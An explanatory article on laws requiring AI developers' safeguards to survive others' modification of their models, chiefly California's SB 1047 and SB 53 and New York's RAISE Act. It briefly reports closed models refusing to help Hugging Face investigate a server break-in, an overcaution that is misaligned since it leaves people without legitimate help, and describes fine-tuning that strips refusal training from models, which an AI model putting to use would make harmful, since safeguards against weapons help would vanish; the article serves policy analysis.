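# Legal duties for AI safeguards to survive modification by others

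## What is a duty for safeguards to survive modification, and why would a law impose one?

A duty for safeguards to survive modification, or survival duty, legally requires the company that first trained an AI model to ensure that the model's protections against harmful use keep working after other people change the model, or at least that the risk from the changed model stays acceptable. The best-known example is in SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. Other laws and codes of practice contain related rules, some much narrower.

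### Weights, fine-tuning and release

A large AI model consists mainly of numbers called weights. California's bill SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (2024), defined a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. A leading model has billions of them. Training such a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey commissioned by the British government. Copying the weights costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model and change it.

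The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, or training the finished model further on new data, typically a much smaller set than the original. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a survey in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Most people fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, such as adapting them to a minority language or to medical note-taking. In a legal text, "modification" can cover more than fine-tuning. SB 1047's term "post-training modification" also covered giving a model access to tools and combining it with other software.

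How much an outsider can change depends on how the developer releases the model. With a closed model, the weights stay on machines that the company controls, and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface (API). Some developers, including OpenAI, let customers fine-tune closed models through the API. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. Nobody can reverse that release, because copies on private machines remain even if hosting sites take down their own.

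### Safeguards inside the model and around it

Suppose a developer has trained a model called Larch to behave in three ways. Larch refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, and it refuses to write sexually explicit fiction. When a user asks about abortion, it describes the main positions even-handedly and does not pick one.

All three behaviours come from training. Workers showed the model when and how to refuse or stay balanced, and training adjusted its weights to match. The behaviours are therefore stored in the weights, mixed in with everything else the model can do, and every copy of the model has them. A developer can also intervene earlier by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

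Other safeguards run outside the model, on the company's servers. A filter may scan what users type and what the model returns, and staff may watch for misuse and close accounts. The company can also withdraw a faulty model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on this point. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made the model excessively flattering. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

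If Larch's developer publishes the weights, other people can run the model without the safeguards on the developer's servers. The developer can publish a filter along with the model, but anyone who downloads both can leave the filter off. The trained behaviours are part of the weights, but a recipient can try to remove them by fine-tuning.

A closed Larch is better protected, but not fully if customers may fine-tune it. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through the API until it acted on harmful instructions. They also describe a study in which harmless, commonly used training data accidentally weakened models' safety training. Such accidents matter for the design of a law because a hospital adapting a model to its own records could undo a safeguard without knowing it.

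### The gap in rules on the original developer

Suppose a legislature orders developers to make their models refuse requests for help with chemical weapons. The developer of a model called Larch complies and publishes its weights. Someone else then posts a modified copy that refuses nothing. The developer has obeyed the law, but instructions for making nerve agents are still available. Williams and colleagues use a nearly identical case to explain how modification can make rules on original developers ineffective.

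Copies of that kind are common. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 altered models and another 8,164 repackaged copies posted between January 2024 and early March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. By late September 2026, the site held more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

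The two counts used different methods, so the gap between them does not measure growth. Many repositories also hold the same weights in different formats, so they are not all distinct models. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face objected to CBS News that altered models are not necessarily harmful, giving an example from the company's experience. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in on its servers, advanced closed models refused to help because they misclassified the investigation as an attack, so the company used open-weight models instead.

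The evidence is better on how much protection an alteration can remove. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests that someone plotting an attack might make, and scored them out of 100 for how consistently they refused. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97, while an altered copy scored about 3.

There is less evidence of actual harm. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models. Williams and colleagues had already noted in 2025 that verifiable cases of harm from modified models were surprisingly rare, possibly because causation is so hard to prove. Image generation is the clear exception. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. For weapons, then,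 the argument for a survival duty rests mostly on what modified models could make possible.

The main attraction of putting the duty on the original developer is that the companies that train the most capable models are few and well funded. A legislature could instead pursue the people who alter the models, but there are thousands of them, from hobbyists to multinational companies, in many countries. However, the original developer did not make the change and cannot foresee every change that someone might make.

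### Three demands that are easy to confuse

"The developer must be responsible for modified models" can mean at least three things, and a developer could satisfy one while failing another.

The duty can mean that the original developer is liable for harm caused by modified copies. Courts would apply such a rule only after harm occurs. If a group removes Larch's refusals, makes a nerve agent with its help and kills people, the victims' families can try to sue Larch's developer as well as the killers. Whether they succeed depends on the legal standard. Under a standard of reasonable care, the developer is not liable if it took the precautions that a sensible company would take against foreseeable harm. Under strict liability, those precautions would not excuse it. Under either standard, the developer chooses its precautions, which might include keeping the weights private or publishing a version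 of Larch with less knowledge of chemistry. It is unclear how existing law would treat such a case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability for modified open-weight models among the unresolved problems for policymakers, and Casper and colleagues point out that blame is hard to assign because these models often pass through many hands and several jurisdictions.

It can also mean durability, which requires the developer to build safeguards that resist removal. A developer can breach this duty even if nobody is harmed. Before publishing Larch, the developer would have to show that the nerve-agent refusal survives attempts to train it away. SB 1047 contained a version of this duty, requiring reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards against catastrophic harm from both the original model and altered copies. Tech Against Terrorism now also wants developers, before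 release, to make refusals harder to remove.

The drafters of a durability rule must decide how much tampering a safeguard has to withstand. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removal difficult enough. If they are right, a rule that required permanent safeguards would amount to a ban on publishing weights. Developers might be able to meet a rule that required safeguards to withstand a set amount of tampering, measured, for example, in computing power or number of training examples.

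The remaining possibility is to require the developer to forbid recipients by contract from removing the safeguard, and to act if they do. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) partly works this way. A company that licenses its content-generating system to others must require them by contract to keep the system's ability to mark its output as AI-made. If the company learns that a licensee has disabled the marking, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. For Larch, the equivalent would be a licence term that forbids removing the nerve-agent refusal.

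Contracts suit a developer that knows its customers. They do much less about anonymous downloads, and revoking a licence does not delete a file, but a duty to include a contract term is easy to comply with. Larch's developer could have an impeccable licence even if a hobbyist could easily strip out the refusal. Under a strict durability rule, the developer could build the most durable refusal available and still face a lawsuit over a copy in which somebody had defeated it. The objection that nobody can make a safeguard permanent is therefore serious against a bill that imposes strict durability, but has almost no force against one that requires a contract term.

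### Which safeguards would have to last?

None of these demands defines what counts as a safeguard. Larch's refusal to help with nerve agents is clearly one. Its refusal to write explicit fiction might be one if the developer meant it to protect children, but it might also reflect the developer's taste or a wish to avoid bad publicity. Its answers on abortion are even harder to classify. The developer could describe them as a protection against political manipulation, while a committed user on either side could see deliberate balance as a political position. The last two behaviours involve value choices, meaning decisions about what a model should refuse, permit, favour or say where reasonable people disagree.

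Companies set all three kinds of behaviour in the same documents. OpenAI, for example, publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, reports that this version put hazardous information under restricted content, erotica under sensitive content that is acceptable in appropriate contexts, and an objective point of view under user-level guidelines, which users can override. When OpenAI presented the updated document, it similarly said that a model should never give detailed instructions for building a bomb, but should answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully, without promoting an agenda.

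Anthropic trains its Claude models using a comparable text, a constitution. In it, Anthropic treats direct help with chemical or biological weapons as hazardous enough to outweigh the free flow of information. Businesses that build on Claude may turn on depictions of violence for fiction, within Anthropic's usage policies. Under the constitution, Claude should also offer balanced perspectives where relevant.

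These companies already distinguish between rules that apply to everyone and rules that customers can override. A statute that simply required "safeguards" to survive modification would not preserve that distinction.

Such a duty could also preserve rules that exist partly to protect the company. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed among its goals preventing serious harm to users and others, and also protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. Anthropic likewise says Claude should weigh reputational, legal, political and financial harm to Anthropic. A company can reasonably protect itself in this way, but it is not obvious why the law should require other people to preserve those rules.

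People who alter models often remove all the refusals together. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes altered models that stop refusing both good and bad requests. A person who wanted only explicit fiction from Larch may therefore end up with a copy that also explains nerve agents. This seems to be a reason to make refusals of the most dangerous requests durable and leave the rest easy to change, if developers can separate them technically.

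Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, a programmer who works on removing refusals from models, complained in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that a very small set of entities decides what is acceptable. A survival duty could back those entities' decisions with legal penalties. If Larch's developer were fined whenever its fiction refusal failed to last, a company's private view of fiction would become de facto law, a rule that people must obey in practice although no public body adopted its content. The reply is that a legislature that orders the nerve-agent refusal to last has made that decision itself, on a matter where almost everyone agrees, and the developer only carries it out.

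Either description can be accurate, depending on how lawmakers word the duty. SB 1047 limited its safeguards to a short list of catastrophes, so it would cover Larch's nerve-agent refusal but not its other two behaviours. A rule covering "safeguards" in general might put Larch's developer in breach if a novelist fine-tuned Larch to write sex scenes.

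## What did California's SB 1047 make developers answer for after others changed their models?

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed an amended version in late August. The final votes were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to Bustamante in a European legal bulletin. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. No court interpreted it, so the best guide to what it would have done is its final text, the California State Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

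SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care but not to guarantee success, and it did not require them to shut down copies on other people's machines. It is less clear which modified copies the duty covered, because the bill's definition of a derivative appears to contain a drafting mistake.

### Which models, copies and harms counted

The duties applied to "covered models", those whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. The most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of that computing power, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing.

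Under SB 1047, a fine-tuned version would have become a new covered model if the fine-tuning itself took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did that fine-tuning would have become a developer, with all the duties of one. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds but not the dollar amounts.

The bill used the term "covered model derivative" for four kinds of copy that still fell to the original developer:

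- an unmodified copy;
- a copy that someone has changed after training by means other than fine-tuning;
- a copy that someone has fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million;
- a copy that someone has combined with other software.

The bill's broader term, "post-training modification", meant any change to a model's capabilities after training. The definition expressly included removing safeguards against hazardous misuse, so the drafters had considered that a hobbyist might remove a model's refusals.

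SB 1047 defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them. The same casualty and damage levels applied when a model acting with little human oversight did something that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. The definition also covered other harms of comparable severity. A nerve-agent attack planned with Larch, the imaginary model, would count if it caused mass casualties, but a single poisoning would not.

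The bill excluded three kinds of harm. The first was harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without such a model. The second was harm from an attacker combining the model with other software, if the model did not materially add to the danger. The third was harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or "materially enable". *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide, explains that judges would often apply a "but-for" test to the third exclusion, asking whether the attacker could have done the same thing without the developer's activities.

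### What the developer had to do

Some duties began before training and others before the developer first used or released the model. Some also covered every derivative, while others covered only those "controlled by the developer".

| Duty | Section | Copies it reached |
|---|---|---|
| Protect against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification | 22603(a)(1) | Derivatives the developer controls |
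| Be able to shut everything down promptly | 22603(a)(2) | Derivatives the developer controls |
| Plan tests of whether derivatives pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | 22603(a)(3)(C) | All derivatives |
| Explain how the tests deal with later modification | 22603(a)(3)(D) and (E) | Any post-training modification |
| Take reasonable care to add other measures against unreasonable risk | 22603(a)(8) | All derivatives |
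| Take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards against critical harm | 22603(b)(3) | All derivatives |
| Take reasonable care to make actions and harms traceable | 22603(b)(4) | All derivatives |
| Do not use or release the model if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | 22603(c) | All derivatives |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | 22603(g) | Derivatives the developer controls |

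The bill did not define "control." The *Section-By-Section Summary* gives the natural reading, that a developer does not control copies of published weights that other people use. If Larch's developer published the weights, the shutdown duty would cover only the copies on the company's own servers.

A developer could carry out most of the wider duties before releasing the model. Before publishing Larch, for instance, the developer could try to remove the nerve-agent refusal by fine-tuning and then measure how much help the altered copy gave. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that explained how the tests assessed such changes, and publish a redacted copy.

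The safeguard duty in section 22603(b)(3) came closest to a durability rule. It aimed to prevent critical harm but did not name any safeguard that had to last, so Larch's developer could have chosen its own precautions. The bill also did not specify how much tampering a safeguard had to withstand, leaving courts to decide which modifications a developer should have prepared for.

The release ban in section 22603(c) was stricter because it did not depend on how careful the developer had been. Suppose tests showed that a few hours of fine-tuning enabled Larch to give competent guidance on nerve agents, and that no available safeguard prevented this. Publishing the weights would probably have been illegal even if the developer had been diligent. The developer might still have been able to offer Larch through an API, where it could refuse to fine-tune the model on dangerous data.

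The traceability duty was less strict. The developer had to take reasonable care, as far as reasonably possible, to ensure that people could reliably attribute a derivative's actions to that derivative. The bill prescribed no method, and someone who can remove a model's refusals can presumably also try to remove an identifying mark.

### Penalties and contracts

Only California's attorney general could enforce these duties, as the law firm Gibson Dunn noted in *Regulating the Future* (2024). Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If the computing power for Larch cost $200 million, the maximum fine would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. These fines applied only if the violation had harmed people or property, involved theft, or created an imminent risk to public safety. The attorney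 general could also seek damages, punitive damages and court orders.

A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, including how it compared with those of similar developers, and whether the developer had followed it.

The bill also voided any contract that made people take on the developer's liability in exchange for access to its products. So Larch's developer could not have published the weights under a licence that made a hospital or hobbyist pay for the developer's own violations. The developer could still have forbidden users to remove the refusal, and a court might have counted that as one precaution among others.

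### Who would have answered for three fine-tunes?

If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, as the thresholds imply, then one dollar buys 10^18 operations, and the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations corresponds to $30 million. Suppose three outsiders fine-tune copies of Larch at that rate.

A rival company spends $40 million to fine-tune Larch, using 4 × 10^25 operations. This passes both fine-tuning thresholds, so the rival's version is a new covered model and the rival is its developer. The rival must write a safety protocol, test the model and answer for the model's derivatives. Larch's original developer is mostly not responsible for the new model, although its protocol should have addressed the possibility that someone would use Larch to create another dangerous covered model.

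Suppose a pharmaceutical company spends $12 million modifying Larch, using 1.2 × 10^25 operations. It has passed the cost threshold but not the computing threshold, so it is not a developer under the bill and has none of a developer's duties. Its version is a derivative, and Larch's developer must answer for it. This is awkward because the pharmaceutical company knows exactly what it did to the model, while Larch's developer may never have heard of the project. Some short summaries of the bill got this case wrong by treating $10 million as the only threshold.

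A hobbyist who removes Larch's refusal to help with nerve agents, using $5,000 of computing (5 × 10^21 operations), falls far below the bill's threshold for becoming a developer. The sponsors intended Larch's developer to remain responsible for modified copies like this one, but the text does not clearly say so.

### The gap for cheap fine-tunes

SB 1047's definition of a derivative includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy that a hobbyist fine-tunes for less is neither a covered model nor a derivative under the fine-tuning clause, even though cheap fine-tuning is the most obvious way to remove a safeguard.

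The sponsors almost certainly did not intend the literal reading. The *Section-By-Section Summary* defines a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model. *Guide to SB 1047*, the commentator Zvi's long reading of the near-final bill, likewise says that fine-tunes costing less than $10 million are the original developer's responsibility. The law firms Gibson Dunn and Pillsbury also summarised the definition without a minimum cost. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that the bill covered derivative projects in which a third party had invested $10 million or more, which is close to the literal text. None of these sources points out the conflict between the literal text and what the sponsors seem to have meant.

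The amendments of August 2024 seem to have added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning costs. Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin’* (2024), a law firm's summary from July, describes the fine-tuning clause with a limit on operations but no minimum cost. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that people who spent less than the new threshold on fine-tuning would not be developers and would have no obligations. The threshold has that effect in the definition of a covered model. In the definition of a derivative, the same phrase releases the original developer from responsibility for fine-tuning that costs less than $10 million.

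Other clauses would have closed much of the gap. The duty to explain how tests assess post-training modification has no minimum cost, so Larch's developer would have had to plan for a $5,000 fine-tune. The safeguard duty and the release ban also apply to the covered model itself, and to harm that it causes or materially enables. If the hobbyist's copy helped someone make a nerve agent, the attorney general could argue that the original Larch had materially enabled the attack. The bill also required courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes.

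A court could also read the clause on copies combined with other software to cover every fine-tuned copy, because nobody can run a model without other software. But then the $10 million minimum would have no effect, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a law pointless. The developer's lawyers could argue that the legislature listed which fine-tunes counted and deliberately left out the rest.

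After a catastrophe, the attorney general would probably have had the better argument. The gap matters more for duties such as traceability, where the bill mentions the covered model's actions separately from those of its derivatives. Larch's developer might have had no duty to make the hobbyist's copy traceable.

Under the literal text, if the hobbyist removed the refusal by editing the weights directly, without training on new data, the copy would be a derivative whatever the edit cost. The fine-tuning clause would also have covered less as computing became cheaper. Once 3 × 10^25 operations cost $10 million or less, a third of the implied price, no run within the limit on operations could cost more than $10 million, so the clause would have covered nothing unless the state agency raised the limit. Zvi expected prices to fall that far by January 2027.

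### How the rules on derivatives changed

As Wiener introduced it, the California State Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required developers to consider later modification before they trained a model. They had to determine whether they could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a "hazardous capability", meaning the ability to make one of the listed catastrophes significantly easier to cause. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. A developer that could exclude the possibility avoided most of the other duties.

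This version of the bill counted any copy of a model as a derivative, however much someone had changed it. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* gives the example of someone who builds on Meta's Llama 3 and leaves the safety question to Meta. *Thoughts on SB 1047* criticises the bill for drawing no reasonable line between making a derivative and training a new model. The shutdown duty covered all copies and derivatives on computers in the possession of "a person", which could apparently mean anyone.

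The March version of the bill had the plainest language on making safeguards last. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), developers that could not rule out hazardous capabilities had to impose reasonable requirements on people who made derivatives of their models. They also had to re-evaluate their safeguards, as reasonably necessary, to ensure that users could not remove or bypass them. The final bill kept an annual re-evaluation but dropped the words about removal and bypass.

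In May, Wiener (2024) invited further amendments in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*. Under the bill as it stood by early June, a fine-tuned model stopped being a derivative if the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the computing power of the original training. Modifiers needed the original figure to apply this rule, so developers had to provide enough information to work it out. Zvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, summarized this requirement as telling people the number so that they could divide by four.

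The Assembly's privacy committee replaced the percentage with the fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. It also closed a loophole in the earlier text, which exempted derivatives from most duties. A developer could have copied its own model to different hardware and claimed the copy was exempt. The amendments made developers responsible for both covered models and derivatives, but limited the shutdown duty to derivatives the developer controlled.

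The committee doubted that original developers could meet the responsibility it was giving them. The limit was nearly a third of the computing power needed to train a covered model, and the committee wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee safety across that range. The committee cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which it estimated at about 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text. It compared this with GPT-4's training data, which leaked specifications put at 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many, though the committee warned that the specifications might be unreliable.

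The committee responded by letting regulators adjust the limit from 2027 as evidence accumulated. A lower limit would have moved responsibility for more fine-tunes from the original developer to the modifier. The August amendments restricted this power by setting a $10 million threshold that no agency could lower. Fine-tuning on 200,000 tokens costs far less than that, so regulators could not have made the modifier responsible for the kind of run that worried the committee.

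The August changes also relaxed the original developer's duties. Developers now had to take reasonable care, rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that their models and derivatives were safe. Wiener also added the exclusion for harms that a developer had not materially enabled and limited the largest fines to cases of actual harm or imminent risk. Zvi credits Anthropic with prompting many of these amendments.

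### Objections and the sponsors' replies

A week before the August amendments, Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener jointly with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group. They argued that developers could not responsibly certify what others would do with a general-purpose tool such as an open model, just as a word processor's developer cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They objected especially to requiring developers to identify tests that would give reasonable assurance about derivatives, and wanted lawmakers to divide responsibility according to what each party could do.

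The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument in comments that the Assembly privacy committee quoted. The Chamber said liability should rest with the user who intended harm, because the developer could not foresee or block every harmful use.

Calvin replied that the amended bill followed ordinary principles of causation. A developer would not be liable if its model did not help the attacker and the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The *Section-By-Section Summary* adds that existing law already required developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. Both documents stress that people who fine-tune on small budgets had no obligations, and the summary notes that developers did not have to shut down published copies outside their control.

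These replies work for the word processor. A kidnapper can write a ransom note by hand, so the software does not materially enable the crime, and a ransom note is far from a critical harm. The replies are less convincing for the models the bill covered. Hardly any attacker could build a $100 million model from scratch, so an attacker who needed such a model would usually have needed the developer's help. The exclusion would then protect the developer only if the attacker could have caused the same harm without the model, for example with a weaker model or a textbook. Otherwise the developer's main defence would be that it had taken reasonable care, and the bill did not specify how much resistance to fine-tuning that required.

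The amendments addressed part of the open-source groups' letter by removing "reasonable assurance" and no longer requiring developers to specify particular tests before training. Mozilla still opposed the bill. LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill* reports Mozilla's concern that the bill would concentrate AI further in a few large companies and make it less safe. That concern applies even if small modifiers have no legal duties, because the original developer may not publish weights for them to modify if the risk of doing so is too high.

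Gibson Dunn expected many of SB 1047's technical requirements to survive a constitutional challenge but thought the assessment provisions might not, because they could unlawfully compel developers to speak. It also noted that nothing in the text limited the bill to developers or models with a connection to California.

### What the veto did and did not settle

Newsom expressed doubts before the veto. According to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024), he told a conference on 17 September that California dominated the field and that he did not want to lose that position.

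In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models by their cost and size. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. The bill also took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data, yet it imposed strict standards on even basic functions of large systems. Newsom still supported safety protocols and said California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

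Newsom did not mention derivatives, fine-tuning or open-weight models when he vetoed the bill, so the veto is weak evidence that he rejected making developers answer for modified copies. Some opponents of the bill nevertheless welcomed the veto as a win for open models. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, a letter in the AI researcher Andrew Ng's newsletter, argues that regulation should rest on evidence of demonstrable risks and thanks several defenders of open source for helping to defeat the bill. Senator Scott Wiener complained in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

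Newsom's objection to size thresholds also applies to the derivative rules, although he did not make the connection, because a copy could count as a derivative only if the original was a covered model. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was far too small to be covered, yet refusals almost disappeared in the altered copy that Tech Against Terrorism tested. SB 1047 would not have made Meta answer for that copy even if the gap for cheap fine-tunes had been closed.

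## Do American frontier AI laws and bills since SB 1047 contain such a duty?

California and New York have enacted frontier AI laws since Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but neither law now requires a model's safeguards to survive modification by others. New York came close in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that required "appropriate safeguards" and tests of whether someone could make a model more dangerous by modifying it, but amendments removed both requirements three months later. Both states now rely mainly on large developers publishing a safety plan and following it. In Congress, a House bill would extend emergency orders to modified models, and Senate negotiators have discussed a general duty of care. Neither had become law by early December 2026.

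| Text | Developers covered | Do copies modified by others count? | Must safeguards survive modification? | Who writes the safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Those that trained a model with over 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Not by name | No | The developer |
| RAISE Act as signed (New York, 2025) | Those that trained such a model and spent over $100 million on computing | Not by name, but tests had to consider modification | Not expressly, though "appropriate safeguards" might have had to | The developer, with courts judging whether they were appropriate |
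| RAISE Act as amended (2026) | As in SB 53 | Not by name | No | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July 2026) | Same operations threshold, with more duties for bigger companies | Only under emergency orders | No | The developer, within federal minimum rules |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill, July 2026) | A federal agency would decide | Unclear from press reports | Unclear; the named safeguard is an ability to shut down | Congress, with the agency filling in details |
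| Senate draft (September 2026) | Those with the most advanced models | No published text | Depends on what counts as reasonable | Undecided |

### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Senator Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), from the policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes SB 1047 as a prior version of SB 53, but the two bills work quite differently.

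California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations. The count includes the original training and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies". SB 53 has no term for derivative models and no rule that moves responsibility from one company to another.

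The three outsiders who fine-tuned Larch spent $40 million, $12 million and $5,000. Under SB 1047, the first would have become a developer with its own duties. Under SB 53, apparently none of them would, because a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. A court might still call their altered copies frontier models, since Larch's original training passed that threshold. But the duty to have a safety plan covers only a large developer's own frontier models, so probably nobody would have to write one for the $40 million version.

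The main duty falls on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, the law's name for a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other topics, how the developer sets danger thresholds, applies mitigations and reviews whether the mitigations are adequate before releasing a model. The developer chooses the thresholds and the mitigations. The only listed topic that concerns tampering with weights is the security of weights that the developer has not released.

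SB 53 addresses modification by others indirectly, at the moment of release. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable and material risk that deployment will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident, for instance through expert-level help with a chemical weapon. Larch's developer can easily foresee that someone will remove the nerve-agent refusal, so a sensible assessment before publishing the weights would cover that. But the law does not specify what the developer must do if the assessment finds a catastrophic risk.

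The developer's duty depends on its plan. Suppose Larch's developer has promised to fine-tune a test copy on 1,000 harmful examples, and to keep the weights private if the copy stops refusing harmful requests. If the developer skips the test, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the plan promises only to "consider" misuse after release, the developer can release the weights once it has considered misuse. It can also weaken an earlier promise if it publishes the revised plan and a justification within 30 days.

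Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, Larch's developer might have to report an attack with an altered copy to the state within 15 days of discovering it. SB 53 does not make the developer pay for the harm, and it has no equivalent of SB 1047's release ban or its duties on safeguards and traceability. The legislature found that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but that finding is not an enforceable duty.

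### New York's RAISE Act, before and after the amendments

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), which was much closer to SB 1047. It covered large developers, meaning companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such training. A frontier model had to pass the same two thresholds as under SB 1047, but the Act also counted as frontier models some smaller ones made by distillation (training a smaller model with a larger one or its outputs). A start-up that distilled Larch for $6 million would have made a frontier model but would have had no duties, because it had not spent enough to count as a large developer.

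The Act did not mention derivatives, but it required a written protocol describing in detail how the developer would test whether someone could misuse or modify the model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Before release, the developer had to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it could not release the model if doing so would create such a risk. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

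The text did not specify whether those safeguards had to survive fine-tuning, but a developer of open weights would have struggled to argue that they did not have to, because releasing a model included making it foreseeably available for modification. Refusal training that an hour of fine-tuning can undo does little to reduce the risk from published weights.

Under the Act, a developer was responsible for harm that another person inflicted only if its activities were a "substantial factor" in the harm, the person's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. If a group had used an altered copy of Larch to kill 100 people with a nerve agent, the attorney general would probably have found "probable consequence" the hardest condition to prove, since very few people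 who download a model are planning an attack. The condition about better design would have favoured durable safeguards. If a known method would have made the refusal much harder to remove, the developer would have had to explain why it had not used that method.

Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That is a fair criticism of the requirement for "appropriate safeguards", which did not specify how much tampering a safeguard had to withstand. The amendments removed this requirement.

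On paper, New York seems to have had something close to a survival duty for about a week in March 2026. The signed Act was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, or about 19 March, and Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) repealed the earlier text and adopted SB 53's definitions and framework duty almost word for word. New York is stricter on some details. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic and report incidents within 72 hours, and penalties for later violations can reach $3 million. The amended Act also keeps a clause from the signed version that lets a developer argue that somebody else was responsible for a harm.

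The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) points out that the amendments removed the "substantial factor" and "probable consequence" wording and left a broader standard. This change is less strict for developers than it sounds, because the standard now mostly determines which risks a developer must write about and which incidents it must report. There is no longer a ban on dangerous releases for it to limit.

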